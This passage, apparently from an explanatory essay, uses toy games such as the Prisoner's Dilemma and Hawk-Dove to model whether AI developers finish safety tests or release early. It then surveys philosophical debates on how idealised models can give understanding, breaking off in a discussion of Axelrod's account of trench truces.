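# Toy game models of cooperation and oversight among AI developers

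## Two-player games and what a toy model is

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. AI developers face such choices. For example, a developer can finish its safety tests before releasing a new system or cut them short to reach the market sooner, and the result of either choice depends partly on what its rivals do. People who write about AI policy often reason about this with very small games, especially the Prisoner's Dilemma and Hawk-Dove. They use the same games to study whether developers will share their test findings and accept inspection. The games are far simpler than the companies, so it helps to know exactly what each game includes before drawing conclusions from it.

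In a made-up example, two developers, A and B, each have a new system almost ready. Each must choose whether to finish its tests or release early, without knowing the other's choice. The four possible outcomes fit in a two-by-two table. The numbers in the example illustrate a pattern and are not measurements.

| | B finishes the tests | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A finishes the tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
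| **A releases early** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A and B are the *players*. The numbers are *payoffs*, with A's first in each cell. A payoff is how much a player values an outcome after counting everything, including revenue, reputation and its share of the harm if something goes wrong. The payoffs here reflect a situation in which a developer that releases early alone takes customers from the other. If both release early, neither gets ahead and both run a higher risk of an accident. For now only the order of the numbers matters, so the argument would be the same with 90, 20, 19 and 0 in place of 4, 3, 2 and 1. It also doesn't depend on comparing A's payoffs with B's, so a 3 for A need not be worth as much as a 3 for B.

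If B finishes its tests, A gets 3 by finishing its own and 4 by releasing early. If B releases early, A gets 1 by finishing and 2 by releasing early. Releasing early is therefore A's *dominant choice*, meaning it does better whatever the other player does. The same holds for B, so both release early and get 2 each, when both could have had 3. The main lesson people usually take from the game is that each developer can gain by cutting safety even though all would be better off if none did. That result depends on the numbers chosen for the table, and we can't tell from the game whether real developers' payoffs have the same order.

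A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. We can find one by checking whether either player in each cell would gain by switching alone. If both developers release early, one that switches to finishing its tests drops from 2 to 1, so that cell is an equilibrium. If both finish their tests, either can go from 3 to 4 by releasing early, so that cell is not an equilibrium. An equilibrium can be a poor outcome, and here both developers would be better off if both finished their tests, since each would get 3 instead of 2.

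Dominance is the less demanding of the two ideas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the argument for defecting works even if each player knows only its own payoffs. A does not need to know what B wants, or even assume that B is rational.

### Five games from four payoffs

Game theorists call finishing the tests *cooperating* and releasing early *defecting*. In their notation, a player gets T (for "temptation") by defecting against a cooperator, R ("reward") when both cooperate, P ("punishment") when both defect, and S ("sucker") by cooperating against a defector. In the table above, T is 4, R is 3, P is 2 and S is 1. The order T > R > P > S defines the Prisoner's Dilemma.

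Deal the same four numbers to the four letters in another order and a different game results. The examples below are constructed.

| Game | Order of payoffs | T, R, P, S in the example | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | 4, 3, 2, 1 | Both defect |
| Hawk-Dove (Chicken) | T > R > S > P | 4, 3, 1, 2 | One defects and the other cooperates (either way round); also a mixed one, each defecting half the time |
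| Stag Hunt | R is best, and P > S | 3, 4, 2, 1 | Both cooperate; both defect; also a mixed one, each defecting half the time |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | 4, 2, 3, 1 | Both defect |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | 3, 4, 1, 2 | Both cooperate |

Two payoff comparisons largely determine the type of game. Against a cooperator, a player does better by defecting if T exceeds R. Against a defector, it does better by defecting if P exceeds S. If both conditions hold, defecting is dominant. If neither holds, cooperating is dominant and the game is Harmony, in which there is no problem to solve. If only the first holds, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, and the game is Hawk-Dove. If only the second holds, each does best by matching the other, and the game is the Stag Hunt, named after a story of two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, though either can catch a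 hare alone.

The Prisoner's Dilemma and Deadlock have the same dominant choice and equilibrium. They differ only in whether the players would rather both cooperate (R above P) or both defect (P above R). So an observer who sees two developers release early cannot tell from their conduct which game they are in. The developers would both welcome a binding agreement to test if they were in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but reject it if they were in Deadlock.

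In a *mixed strategy*, a player assigns each option a probability and lets a randomising device choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory* give the example of flipping a fair coin between Hawk and Dove. The *mixed equilibria* in the table are Nash equilibria in which players randomise, and each player's probabilities must give the other the same expected payoff from both options. In the Hawk-Dove row, suppose B defects with probability d. A then expects 3(1 − d) + 2d = 3 − d from cooperating and 4(1 − d) + 1d = 4 − 3d from defecting. The two are equal when d is one half.

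In the Stag Hunt, the same calculation also gives one half, but there it is a tipping point. A should cooperate if it thinks B is less than 50% likely to defect, and defect if it thinks the chance is higher. Two developers in a Stag Hunt could want the same outcome and still both release early because they mistrust each other.

Mixed equilibria depend on the sizes of the payoffs and not only on their order. The glossary entry *Hawk-Dove Game* describes two drivers heading straight at each other. If one stays on course and the other swerves, the first gets 1 and the second gets −1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if they crash, each gets −100. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver stays on course one time in a hundred, so they crash once in ten thousand meetings. If the crash payoff were even lower, each driver would stay on course less often.

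### Where the Prisoner's Dilemma came from

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher usually get the credit for discovering the game. Both worked at the RAND Corporation, where mathematicians were applying game theory to military strategy after the Second World War. They doubted that what are now called Nash equilibria were the natural "solutions" of games, and they wanted to know whether real people would reach them. Early in 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play a game with these payoffs one hundred times in a row. The colleagues did not defect in every round. Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, replied that this did not make defection irrational in a game played only once, because playing a hundred rounds is a different game from playing one.

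Albert Tucker made up the story of the prisoners for an audience of psychologists at Stanford. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole, and if both keep silent, they get token sentences on a lesser charge. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both confess than if they both keep silent. Many accounts also credit Tucker with the name "prisoner's dilemma", but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is first known to have appeared in print in a 1957 book by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

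### Hawk-Dove, with a prize and a cost

Hawk-Dove came out of biology. Male animals of the same species fight over mates and territory, yet they seldom fight as hard as they could. Some male snakes wrestle without using their fangs. Biologists used to explain this restraint as good for the species. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) asked whether it could be good for the individual.

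They answered with a computer simulation of five fighting styles. A "Hawk" always used dangerous tactics, a "Mouse" fled at the first sign of them, and a "Retaliator" fought harmlessly unless attacked. Winning added 60 points, serious injury subtracted 100, and every dangerous move had a 10% chance of causing such an injury. After 2,000 simulated contests for each pairing, Hawks averaged −19.5 points against other Hawks, while a Mouse facing a Hawk averaged 19.5. So a population of Hawks would not last, because animals that ran away would out-reproduce them. No other style did better against Retaliators than Retaliators did against each other. The two men also noted that if each dangerous move had a 90% chance of causing serious injury, Hawk would become the stable style, because whoever struck first would usually win.

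*The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) worked out a much simpler game with two strategies, Hawk and Dove. Textbooks often credit this game to the earlier paper, which has no Dove strategy and no table of this game's payoffs. Two animals contest a prize worth V. A Hawk escalates until it wins or gets hurt. A Dove makes threatening displays and retreats if the other escalates. When two Hawks fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by C. (Maynard Smith and Parker used D where C is now usual.) A Hawk that meets a Dove takes the whole prize. Two Doves settle the contest without injury, and each has an even chance of the prize. The table entries give the payoff to the animal on the left.

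| | against a Hawk | against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 | V |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 |

In the general notation, T = V, R = V/2, P = (V − C)/2 and S = 0. If C is larger than V, the average payoff from a fight between Hawks is negative, so P is less than S and the payoffs are in the Hawk-Dove order.

Now let h be the share of Hawks that an animal can expect to meet. Its average payoffs are:

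- as a Hawk: h(V − C)/2 + (1 − h)V
- as a Dove: (1 − h)V/2

At equilibrium, the Hawk's and Dove's payoffs are equal. Subtracting the Dove's payoff from the Hawk's, setting the difference to zero and multiplying by two gives h(V − C) + (1 − h)V = 0, which simplifies to V − hC = 0. So the equilibrium share of Hawks, h, is V/C, the prize divided by the cost of injury.

As a constructed example, let V be 4 and C be 10. The population is then stable when 40% are Hawks. Two Hawks meet in 16% of contests (0.4 × 0.4), and both types average 1.2 points, whereas an all-Dove population would average 2. If the share of Hawks rises to 50%, Hawks average 0.5 points and Doves average 1, so the share falls back. If it drops to 30%, Hawks average 1.9 points and Doves average 1.4, so the share rises again.

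Making the prize worth more than the injury is enough to turn Hawk-Dove into a Prisoner's Dilemma. If we swap the two numbers, so that the prize is worth 10 and an injury subtracts 4, a Hawk gets 3 against another Hawk, where a Dove would get 0, and 10 against a Dove, where a Dove would get 5. Escalating is now dominant, yet two Hawks get only 3 each while two Doves would get 5. T, R, P and S are 10, 5, 3 and 0.

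The 40% figure also holds only if nothing distinguishes the two contestants. Suppose one found the territory first, the other came later, and both know this. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that the mixture is then no longer stable, even if being first affects neither the value of the prize nor the outcome of a fight. Instead, the contestants follow a convention in which the owner escalates and the latecomer retreats, or the other way round. These are the two unmixed equilibria in the table of five games. The claim in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) that Hawk-Dove has no equilibrium in unmixed choices is therefore true only if both players must follow the same rule.

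### Two ways to read the same table

Luce and Raiffa's players reason about their payoffs, which snakes presumably don't do. Maynard Smith described the difference in a 1997 interview with Richard Dawkins, Web of Stories' *Developing the Evolutionary Stable Strategy theory*. In classical game theory, he said, you work out what a reasonable man would do if he can assume that his opponent is reasonable too. An animal is "probably as thick as two planks", so there is no need to suppose that it is clever.

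A game can be read as a model of rational choice, in which the players know their payoffs and each picks the best reply to what it expects the other to do. It can also be read as a model of how behaviour spreads through a population. In that case, payoffs represent numbers of offspring or, among people and firms, how readily others adopt a practice that works. The central idea in this second reading is the *evolutionarily stable strategy*, a behaviour that no rare alternative can outperform once nearly everyone follows it. Every evolutionarily stable strategy is also a Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria are not evolutionarily stable.

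A constructed example illustrates the second reading. Many developers meet in random pairs with the payoffs of the first table, and half of them finish their tests. The finishers average 2, the early releasers average 3, and the overall average is 2.5. Each period, the share of developers following a practice is multiplied by the ratio of that practice's average payoff to the overall average, which is a simple form of what evolutionary game theorists call the *replicator dynamics*. The share of finishers in the next period is 50% × 2/2.5, or 40%. After that it is 30%, then about 21%. The overall average also falls, from 2.5 to 2.4 to 2.3. Early release spreads because developers copy whoever is doing well, without anyone reasoning about the dilemma.

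A mixed equilibrium may make more sense on this reading, because it doesn't require any company to choose its release date at random, which few people imagine companies doing. The arithmetic is the same for both meanings of 40% Hawks that Maynard Smith and Parker pointed out: every animal escalates in 40% of its contests, or 40% of the animals always escalate and the rest never do.

The rational-choice reading requires players who understand their situation, while the reading in which successful behaviour spreads requires many encounters and enough time for success to show. A few companies making a few large releases a year have rather few encounters and little time for this to happen.

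### Toy models, idealisation and abstraction

A *toy model* is a very simple, heavily idealised model, meant to show how something could work rather than to predict it in detail. Hawk-Dove, for example, reduces a fight between two stags to a choice between two moves with payoffs of 4, 2, 0 and −3. Broom and Rychtar, in *Mating Games*, use it to bring out certain features, such as restraint over valuable prizes, and disclaim any exact fit to a particular situation. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, do not use the term pejoratively. On their account, a toy model is strongly idealised, represents only a few of the causes at work, and refers to some phenomenon in the world. They draw no sharp line between toy models and others. Simplicity and idealisation both come in degrees, and a climate model with thousands of interacting parts is far from the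 simple end.

A model's *target* is the real situation it is meant to represent. A payoff table has no target until somebody supplies one. The numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 apply to AI developers only once a modeller says that "defect" stands for releasing early. The same table fits Tucker's prisoners, and it fits two people who each want the other's cap and must decide separately whether to hand over their own. Each is better off keeping their cap whatever the other does, but both would rather swap than both keep. The mathematics is equally true of all three situations, so its correctness is not evidence that the model suits any one of them.

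Models depart from their targets in two ways. An *idealisation* is a deliberate assumption that the modeller knows is false of the target, such as treating ice as frictionless when real ice has a little friction. An *abstraction* leaves out a feature of the target without misrepresenting it, as when a model of the solar system gives only the positions of the planets and omits their colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Models in Science* attributes this way of distinguishing the two to the philosophers Martin Jones and Peter Godfrey-Smith. Usage varies, and Reutlinger and colleagues count both as idealisation.

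The developers' table contains plenty of abstractions and idealisations. It leaves out what the two systems do and what the tests look for, which are abstractions. It also assumes that there are exactly two developers, that they are identical, and that each has just two options and knows what every outcome is worth to it. These assumptions are all false, so they are idealisations. Some omissions are harder to classify, because leaving something out is harmless only if it makes no difference to the result. For example, the table doesn't include a third developer. If a third developer would change what A gains by releasing early, then the table is wrong to make A's payoff depend on B alone.

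False assumptions can be acceptable in a model that aims to show how something could happen, but they can affect its results, and sometimes the effect can be calculated. The V and C table assumes that two Doves lose nothing by displaying to settle their contest. Lecture notes from the University of Helsinki (2011) assume instead that displaying uses up, on average, everything the Doves stood to gain, so a Dove gets an average of 0 against another Dove instead of V/2. The share of Hawks becomes 2V/(V + C). With a prize of 4 and an injury loss of 10, Hawks go from 40% of the population to 57%, and fights between two Hawks go from 16% of contests to 33%. Hawks and Doves still coexist, but the percentages depend on an assumption about Doves that nobody had any particular reason to believe.

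## How a model with false assumptions can give understanding

Scientists in many fields feel that they understand something better for having worked through a toy model of it. It isn't obvious how that can be so. Three claims each look reasonable:

1. To understand why something happens, a person must grasp an explanation of it that is true, or close to true.
2. Toy models are false of their targets.
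3. Toy models help people understand those targets.

If an explanation has to be true, then a model with false assumptions explains nothing, and people who think it helped them understand something are mistaken. Reutlinger and colleagues call the demand for truth the *veridicality condition* and find it in most philosophical theories of explanation. They also describe a harsher version of the worry, that toy models may be "mathematized science fiction", no more informative about the world than fairy tales.

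Philosophers have tried rejecting or weakening each of the three claims. Some hold that the models, read properly, are not really false. Others deny that understanding requires truth, and still others accept that it does but expect less from toy models. Many of them argue over the same example, the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of housing segregation.

### Schelling's coins

Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, describes a version played with dimes and pennies on an 8-by-8 grid. The player scatters the coins over the grid and leaves some squares empty. A coin is "content" if at least a third of the coins on the eight surrounding squares are of its own kind. The player moves each discontented coin to the nearest empty square where it would be content, and continues until no discontented coins remain.

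A constructed example shows why one move leads to others. A penny has eight neighbours, three pennies and five dimes. Three out of eight is more than a third, so it stays. Then one of the three neighbouring pennies moves away, leaving its square empty. The first penny now has two pennies among seven neighbours, or 29%, so it moves too, and each penny it leaves behind has one fewer neighbour of its own kind. By the end, dimes and pennies usually occupy separate blocks. Sugden repeated the exercise on a computer and got the same sharp segregation. This happens even though the rule lets a coin stay where its neighbours of the other kind outnumber those of its own kind two to one.

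Many social scientists think they learned something about segregation from Schelling's coin model, even though it is hopeless as a description of Chicago. People don't live on a grid, they don't know the colour of everyone around them, and they can't always move when they want to. The model also ignores income and education, and it starts with inhabitants scattered at random, as no real city did.

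### Models with a theory behind them

Reutlinger and colleagues keep the requirement of truth but distinguish two kinds of toy model. They call a toy model *embedded* if it is a model of a well-confirmed theory, and *autonomous* if it isn't. Their example of an embedded model contains only the Sun and one planet. From Newton's laws, a student can derive that the planet moves in an ellipse. The real Earth also feels the pull of the Moon and the other planets, so the model is false. But Newton's laws also cover those pulls, so a physicist can add the missing bodies and calculate how far they shift the orbit. The shift is small, so the simple model is approximately true, and a student who grasps it understands how the Earth actually moves. This is *how-actually* understanding. A theory can justify a model's false assumptions in other ways, but it must justify them somehow, and the explanation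 itself must remain true.

Schelling's model has no such theory behind it. There are no established laws of housing from which to work out how differences in income would affect the coins. A modeller can invent a rule about income, run the model again and compare the result with data, but that is trial and error. So Reutlinger and colleagues think that Schelling gave a *how-possibly explanation*, an account of how something could come about, without claiming that it did come about that way. They say this of some autonomous models, including Schelling's, and leave open whether others can do more.

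Another of their examples shows that borrowing good mathematics doesn't make a model embedded. In 2000, Drăgulescu and Yakovenko modelled an economy as if it were a gas. In the model, two people meet at random, pool all their money and divide it at random. For example, if one has 30 and the other has 70, and the first draws a 20% share, they part with 20 and 80. After many such meetings, the distribution of money has roughly the shape of the income distribution in many real economies. The model is still autonomous, because its mathematics comes from statistical mechanics, which physicists have confirmed very well for molecules but nobody has confirmed for people with money.

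By the same reasoning, a developer game is an autonomous toy model, and by itself it is likely to give only how-possibly understanding. Game theory doesn't support it as Newton's laws support the model of the planet, because game theory contains no information about what AI companies gain or lose by cutting tests short, or about whether they choose their best replies. Hawk-Dove has a better claim to be embedded when it is about animals, because evolutionary theory explains why behaviour that leaves more offspring spreads. That explanation doesn't support the same payoff table when it is applied to companies.

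The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks hold that scientific understanding takes more than a theory that is easy to follow, since astrology is easy to follow too. Reutlinger and colleagues read them as dismissing how-possibly understanding on these grounds, and reply that it has respectable uses. Some questions are about what is possible, such as whether segregation could arise without racist attitudes. Simple models are also good for teaching, and they can lead to better ones. For example, later modellers changed the money game so that people save part of what they have before each exchange. In the constructed example, if both people save half first, they end up with 25 and 75 instead of 20 and 80. The version with saving fits income data better than the original.

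How-possibly explanations are too easy to invent. Two developers could both cut their tests short because each would gain by doing so alone, or because their chief executives consult the same astrologer. We need evidence about the developers to tell which explanation deserves attention.

A more realistic model can be harder to understand. The sociologist Peter Hedström simulated unemployment among 87,924 young people in Stockholm, using demographic data on their ages, marital status and backgrounds. Reutlinger and colleagues doubt that anyone can hold such a model in mind. On their definition, understanding requires both an explanation and a person who grasps it, so a model can give less understanding as it becomes more accurate.

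### False parts that make no difference

The philosopher Michael Strevens offers an account of how toy models can give understanding even if understanding requires truth. As Reutlinger and colleagues present his view, we should read a false assumption in a good model as a true statement that some factor makes no difference to the outcome. They attribute a similar view to Michael Weisberg. For example, physicists can derive the ideal gas law by treating molecules as if they took up no room. Real molecules do take up room, but in a thin gas this hardly affects the relation between pressure and volume. Someone who reads the assumption this way learns that the size of the molecules doesn't matter here.

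The model assumes two identical developers, and we can first check whether the result depends on their being identical. Only the order of the payoffs in the developers' table (4, 3, 2 and 1) matters, not their size, so both developers still release early even if one cares far more about the outcome than the other.

Differences in how the developers rank the outcomes matter more. Suppose B most prefers that both finish their tests (4), then that only B releases early (3), then that only A does (2), and least of all that both do (1). B now does better by finishing its tests, whatever A does. A releases early and gets 4, more than the 3 it would get if both finished, so it is no longer true that both would be better off if neither cut safety. The assumption that developers are identical is therefore harmless if real developers' payoffs differ only in degree, but seriously wrong if they rank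 the outcomes differently.

To test the assumption that there are two developers, we need to specify where the payoffs come from. In another constructed example, a market is worth 30. Developers that release early divide it equally, and each bears a risk that costs it 12. If nobody releases early, all the developers share the market without that cost. A developer that finishes its tests while a rival releases early gets nothing.

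| How many release early | With two developers | With three developers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 each | 10 each |
| One | 18 for that one, 0 for the other | 18 for that one, 0 for the others |
| Two | 3 each | 3 for each of the two, 0 for the third |
| Three | (not possible) | −2 each |

With two developers, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 15 if both finish their tests and 3 if both release early. If only one releases early, it gets 18 and the other gets 0. With three developers, releasing early is no longer always the best choice. If two release early, the third gets −2 by joining them and 0 by finishing its tests, so it does better to finish them. In every equilibrium without randomising, two developers release early and get 3 each, while the third finishes its tests and gets 0. Each would get 10 if all three finished their tests.

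So whether the number of developers makes a difference depends on what we are trying to explain. In this example, it matters for explaining why *every* developer cuts its tests short, but not for explaining why they all end up worse off than if they had all finished testing.

Strevens's reading therefore works only once we know which factors make a difference. For gases, physicists have a theory to help them find out. Reutlinger and colleagues object that we cannot simply assume that income has no effect on segregation, or that it doesn't matter whether people know who their neighbours are. For developers, the factors to check would include public reputation, legal liability and the possibility that staff resign in protest. Changing the assumptions one at a time can show which of them matter inside the model, but we need evidence about companies to learn which matter in practice.

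James Nguyen goes further and denies that toy models are false. In *It's not a game*, he argues that a model can represent its target accurately without being similar to it, as long as people interpret the model appropriately. On this view, toy models give up precision for generality. Someone reading the developers' table this way might take it to mean that any developer gains by cutting its tests short alone and loses when everyone does so, which could be perfectly accurate. They would not take it as a claim that there are two identical firms.

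Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain*, argues that a toy model can accurately represent both an outcome and its supposed explanation and still only *possibly* explain the outcome. For example, two developers might each stand to gain by being the only one to release early, yet both release early because their engineers wrongly believe that the tests are complete. The table would be right about both the payoffs and the outcome, but the payoffs would not be the reason for the early releases.

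### Fictions that resemble the world

Catherine Elgin, a philosopher who works on knowledge and art, does not require everything in an explanation to be true. She treats models rather like samples. A paint card is much smaller than a wall and made of different stuff, but it has the colour the wall will have and is meant to show people that colour. Elgin says that the card *exemplifies* the colour because it both has the colour and refers to it. A false model can likewise exemplify a feature it shares with its target, and make that feature easier to notice than it is in the target. The developers' table could exemplify a conflict between what is best for each developer and what is best for both.

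We can trust a paint card because the manufacturer matches it to the paint in the tin. Nobody has matched the payoff table to AI companies in that way, so we have to study the real developers to know whether they share the feature. The table may still help people recognise the conflict when they look.

Sugden, who builds economic models himself, has a different account of how a fictional model can tell us about the world. Some of his colleagues compare models to laboratory experiments, which seal off outside influences so that we can study one cause by itself. He doubts that this fits Schelling's model, and asks what we would have to seal off to make a real city such as Norwich like a checkerboard. Schelling constructed the grid rather than arriving at it by removing things from a city. Putting an "if" in front of every assumption (if people lived on a grid, if they came in just two colours,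 and so on) doesn't help either, because that leaves a theorem about checkerboards, with almost nothing in it about cities.

Sugden proposes that we reason from a model world to the real one much as we reason from one real case to another. Someone who has found segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia, Detroit and Pittsburgh will expect to find it in Cleveland, assuming that similar forces are at work there. On this view, Schelling's checkerboards are additional, imaginary cities. In them, mild preferences about neighbours lead to sharp segregation, with boundaries that move over time. Real American cities also have sharp segregation and moving boundaries, and there is evidence that many people have at least mild preferences of this kind, so it is reasonable to suspect that the same cause is at work. This inference is inductive, so it could be wrong even if every step before it is right.

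A conclusion about the real world drawn from a model deserves more confidence when the model world is more *credible*, meaning that we can more easily accept that the world could have been like that. Sugden compares a credible model to a realistic novel, in which the events are invented but the characters behave as such people would. A hero called Frank who is 48 and lives in Ipswich can still be typical of middle-aged Englishmen, but the name Duck Bill Platypus would make him implausible. By this standard, arbitrary payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 are acceptable. It would be worse to assume that developers calculate every payoff exactly but never notice that they will face the same rivals next year, because anyone who calculated that carefully would notice.

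A model can be credible although its main result is false. In George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market, owners know the quality of their own cars, while buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Any car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer as to its owner. Suppose the price is 1,000 and quality is spread evenly from zero upwards. Only owners who value their cars at 1,000 or less will sell. Those cars are worth 500 on average to their owners, and therefore 750 to buyers, who won't pay 1,000. The same thing happens at other prices, so nobody sells a car. But people do sell used cars every day. Sugden reads Akerlof as describing, in an extreme form, a real tendency for trade to shrink when sellers know more than buyers. If we read developer games the same way, a company that finishes its tests doesn't refute a game in which no company does.

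That generosity can make a model impossible to refute. Akerlof cites markets that resemble his model in support of it. He treats guarantees and brand names as institutions that counteract the problem, so they also count as support. Sugden remarks that, by the standards of the philosopher Karl Popper, this has all the hallmarks of pseudo-science. People could defend a developer game in the same way, by citing companies that cut their tests short as support and saying that regulation or concern for reputation held back the companies that didn't.

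Sugden thinks that nobody has really succeeded in justifying induction of any kind, and he does not claim to have justified the inference from a model to the world. He leans towards David Hume's view that induction rests on associations that people find natural. If so, a game about AI developers might persuade us because its story is familiar, whether or not real companies resemble its players.

### Changing one's mind about what is possible

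Perhaps we can learn from a model without establishing that it resembles anything. Grüne-Yanoff, in *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally*, says that people learn from a model if it justifies a change in their confidence in some hypothesis. He focuses mainly on hypotheses that something is necessary or impossible. Before Schelling, he writes, many people believed that segregation required racist preferences. Schelling's checkerboard model produces segregation from a mere preference not to be in the minority, and nothing we know rules out a similar process in a city. So we should be less confident that racist preferences are necessary, even if nobody can show that the checkerboard represents Chicago. A city official who had relied on that belief might then have reason to change policy. Philosophers in this debate call such models *minimal models*.

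A model can also show that apparent counterevidence doesn't refute a hypothesis. According to one theory, people value a future reward in inverse proportion to how long they must wait for it. That should make them very impulsive, yet George Ainslie says most addicts eventually overcome their addiction. Ainslie devised a model in which people predict their later choices from their present ones, and the prediction affects what they choose now. With this addition, the same preferences lead to only moderate impulsiveness. He admits that controlled experiments can't study this process, but if the process is possible, moderate impulsiveness does not rule out the theory.

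Grüne-Yanoff finds several aims behind how-possibly explanations. Some modellers begin with conditions that actually hold and look for a process that could have produced an actual result. Others begin with imaginary conditions and study what a general kind of process can do. Still others offer a fairly complete explanation and hope that evidence for it will turn up. A developer game with invented payoffs is a study of what incentives can do. It would come closer to explaining real conduct if someone estimated the payoffs from the sales and accident risks of actual companies.

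Other philosophers have argued that we shouldn't judge all toy models by how well they represent something. Joshua Luczak argues in *Talk about toy models* (2017), using an example from physics, that they can serve important purposes without representing anything. In *Probing Possibilities* (2019), Axel Gelfert argues that we can learn from such models what could exist as well as what does.

Sugden considered interpreting Schelling as only offering a counterexample, but rejected that reading. Schelling discusses real behaviour at length, including where black and white players sit in the cafeteria of a baseball training camp. This discussion would be irrelevant if he only wanted to show that segregation without strong prejudice was conceivable.

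The philosopher Roberto Fumagalli thinks even the modest reading is too strong, and denies that we can learn about real-world targets from minimal models. Reutlinger and colleagues report his related claim that such models can help explain what actually happens only if modellers add true information about the target. Schelling's model supports this claim. The coins by themselves show only that coins moved according to a certain rule end up in blocks. To conclude anything about cities, we have to add that people might have similar preferences and be able to act on them, and any knowledge we have of that comes from observing people.

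Grüne-Yanoff agrees that we learn from a model only in combination with what we already know or believe. He says that a being with unlimited powers of reasoning would not need the model, but would not need an accurate one either. The rest of us can believe all the premises for years without noticing what follows from them. This is a good reply, but in making it he concedes that the model supplies no new evidence about the world. It also means that what people learn depends on what they believed beforehand. For example, an official who never thought that segregation required racism has no such belief to correct.

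### One sentence about developers

In the game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, developers who all want safety can still end up unsafe, if "want safety" means that each would rather both finish their tests than both release early. If it means that each prefers both finishing to every other outcome, the same is true in the Stag Hunt when the developers mistrust each other. We still need to ask what either game lets us conclude about AI companies.

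Suppose a legislator argues that rules on testing are unnecessary because the head of every AI company sincerely wants its systems to be safe. This argument assumes that sincere developers can't produce an unsafe result. For Grüne-Yanoff, the game is a good reason to be less confident of that assumption, provided that nothing we know about the companies rules out the game's payoffs. The game would not yet give the legislator any reason to think that the companies *will* end up unsafe, or that rules would help. On Fumagalli's view, the legislator would have learned that the argument is weak but nothing about AI companies.

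If the companies turned out to be unsafe, Reutlinger and colleagues' account would let us add incentives to the list of possible causes, alongside incompetence, bad luck and indifference to safety. On Elgin's account, investigators would look for whether each company would gain by being the only one to cut its tests short, but lose if they all did so. The game would help investigators understand how the facts about the companies are connected only if they found that pattern in the companies themselves.

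Sugden would allow a bolder conclusion, that real developers who want safety have some tendency to end up less safe than they would like. Our confidence in it should depend on how believable the game's developers are as companies. People who think the heads of AI companies talk to each other, care what their rivals will do next year and worry about lawsuits should be less confident in it than people who think these things hardly matter.

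Strevens's account would support the strongest conclusion, that developers end up unsafe *because of* the order of their payoffs. To reach it, we would need to know that real payoffs come in that order, that developers act on them, and that whatever the game leaves out makes no difference to the result. A government would also need this conclusion before relying on the Prisoner's Dilemma, rather than Deadlock, to argue that developers would welcome a binding agreement on testing.

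## Whether the Prisoner's Dilemma has explained any real case

A good record of explaining real events would be some reason to expect the Prisoner's Dilemma to explain what AI developers do. The philosophers Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, looked for such a record and found very little. JSTOR, a database of academic journals, listed almost 16,000 articles about the game since 1960. Most of the work they found develops the theory or reports laboratory experiments. Very little of it examines a price war, treaty or battle closely enough to show that the game explains it.

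### What they count as an explanation

They ask for causal explanations, and they adopt the philosopher James Woodward's theory that a cause explains an effect if changing the cause would change the effect. So to explain an event as a Prisoner's Dilemma is to claim that the players would have acted differently if somebody had changed the payoffs to those of a different game.

They also consider an easier standard, on which a theory explains things by bringing many of them under one pattern. The Prisoner's Dilemma seems to meet that part of the standard, since people have applied it to subjects as different as gender relations and bacteria. But Philip Kitcher, who developed the standard, also required a theory to rule some things out. It is too easy to make a game fit, because almost any conduct can be described as maximising something.

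Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To explain an event with the Prisoner's Dilemma is to claim that the players' situation, beliefs, desires and rationality caused it.
2. An idealised model can support that claim only if its false assumptions don't matter in the case at hand.
3. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they usually do matter, because people's choices depend heavily on context. Levels of cooperation vary a great deal even among situations that closely resemble the game.
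4. The game might still explain a few important cases, but showing this takes detailed evidence about each one, and researchers have rarely tried.
5. The most famous detailed attempt, on truces in the First World War, fails.
6. That attempt is not an unusually weak one, because better ones are hard to find.

They conclude that the game has largely failed to explain anything of interest to social scientists or biologists. They did not survey the whole literature, and they admit that a single case doesn't prove much, so their conclusion depends heavily on the sixth premise.

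### The trenches as a repeated game

Between the big battles on the Western Front, enemy soldiers often left each other alone, a practice known as "live and let live" that the generals on both sides wanted stopped. A British staff officer was astonished to see Germans walking about within rifle range while the British took no notice. The sociologist Tony Ashworth documented the practice in a 1980 book, using diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions. The political scientist Robert Axelrod drew on this evidence in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) to argue that the quiet sectors were a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

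Axelrod's players are battalions of about a thousand men, separated by 100 to 400 yards of no man's land. Each can shoot to kill or deliberately avoid causing damage. Weakening the enemy would help a battalion survive if a major battle came, so Axelrod reasons that shooting to kill is better whether or not the enemy does the same (T > R and P > S). If both shoot to kill, both suffer for little or no relative gain, so both prefer mutual restraint to mutual shooting (R > P).

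In a single encounter, both would therefore shoot to kill. But the same units faced each other for long periods, so each could retaliate later for what the other did. One way to do so is *Tit for Tat*, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. In a constructed example with daily payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a battalion faces an enemy who plays Tit for Tat for ten days. If the battalion holds its fire throughout, it gets 30. If it shoots to kill every day, it gets 4 on the first day and 2 on each of the other nine, or 22 in all.

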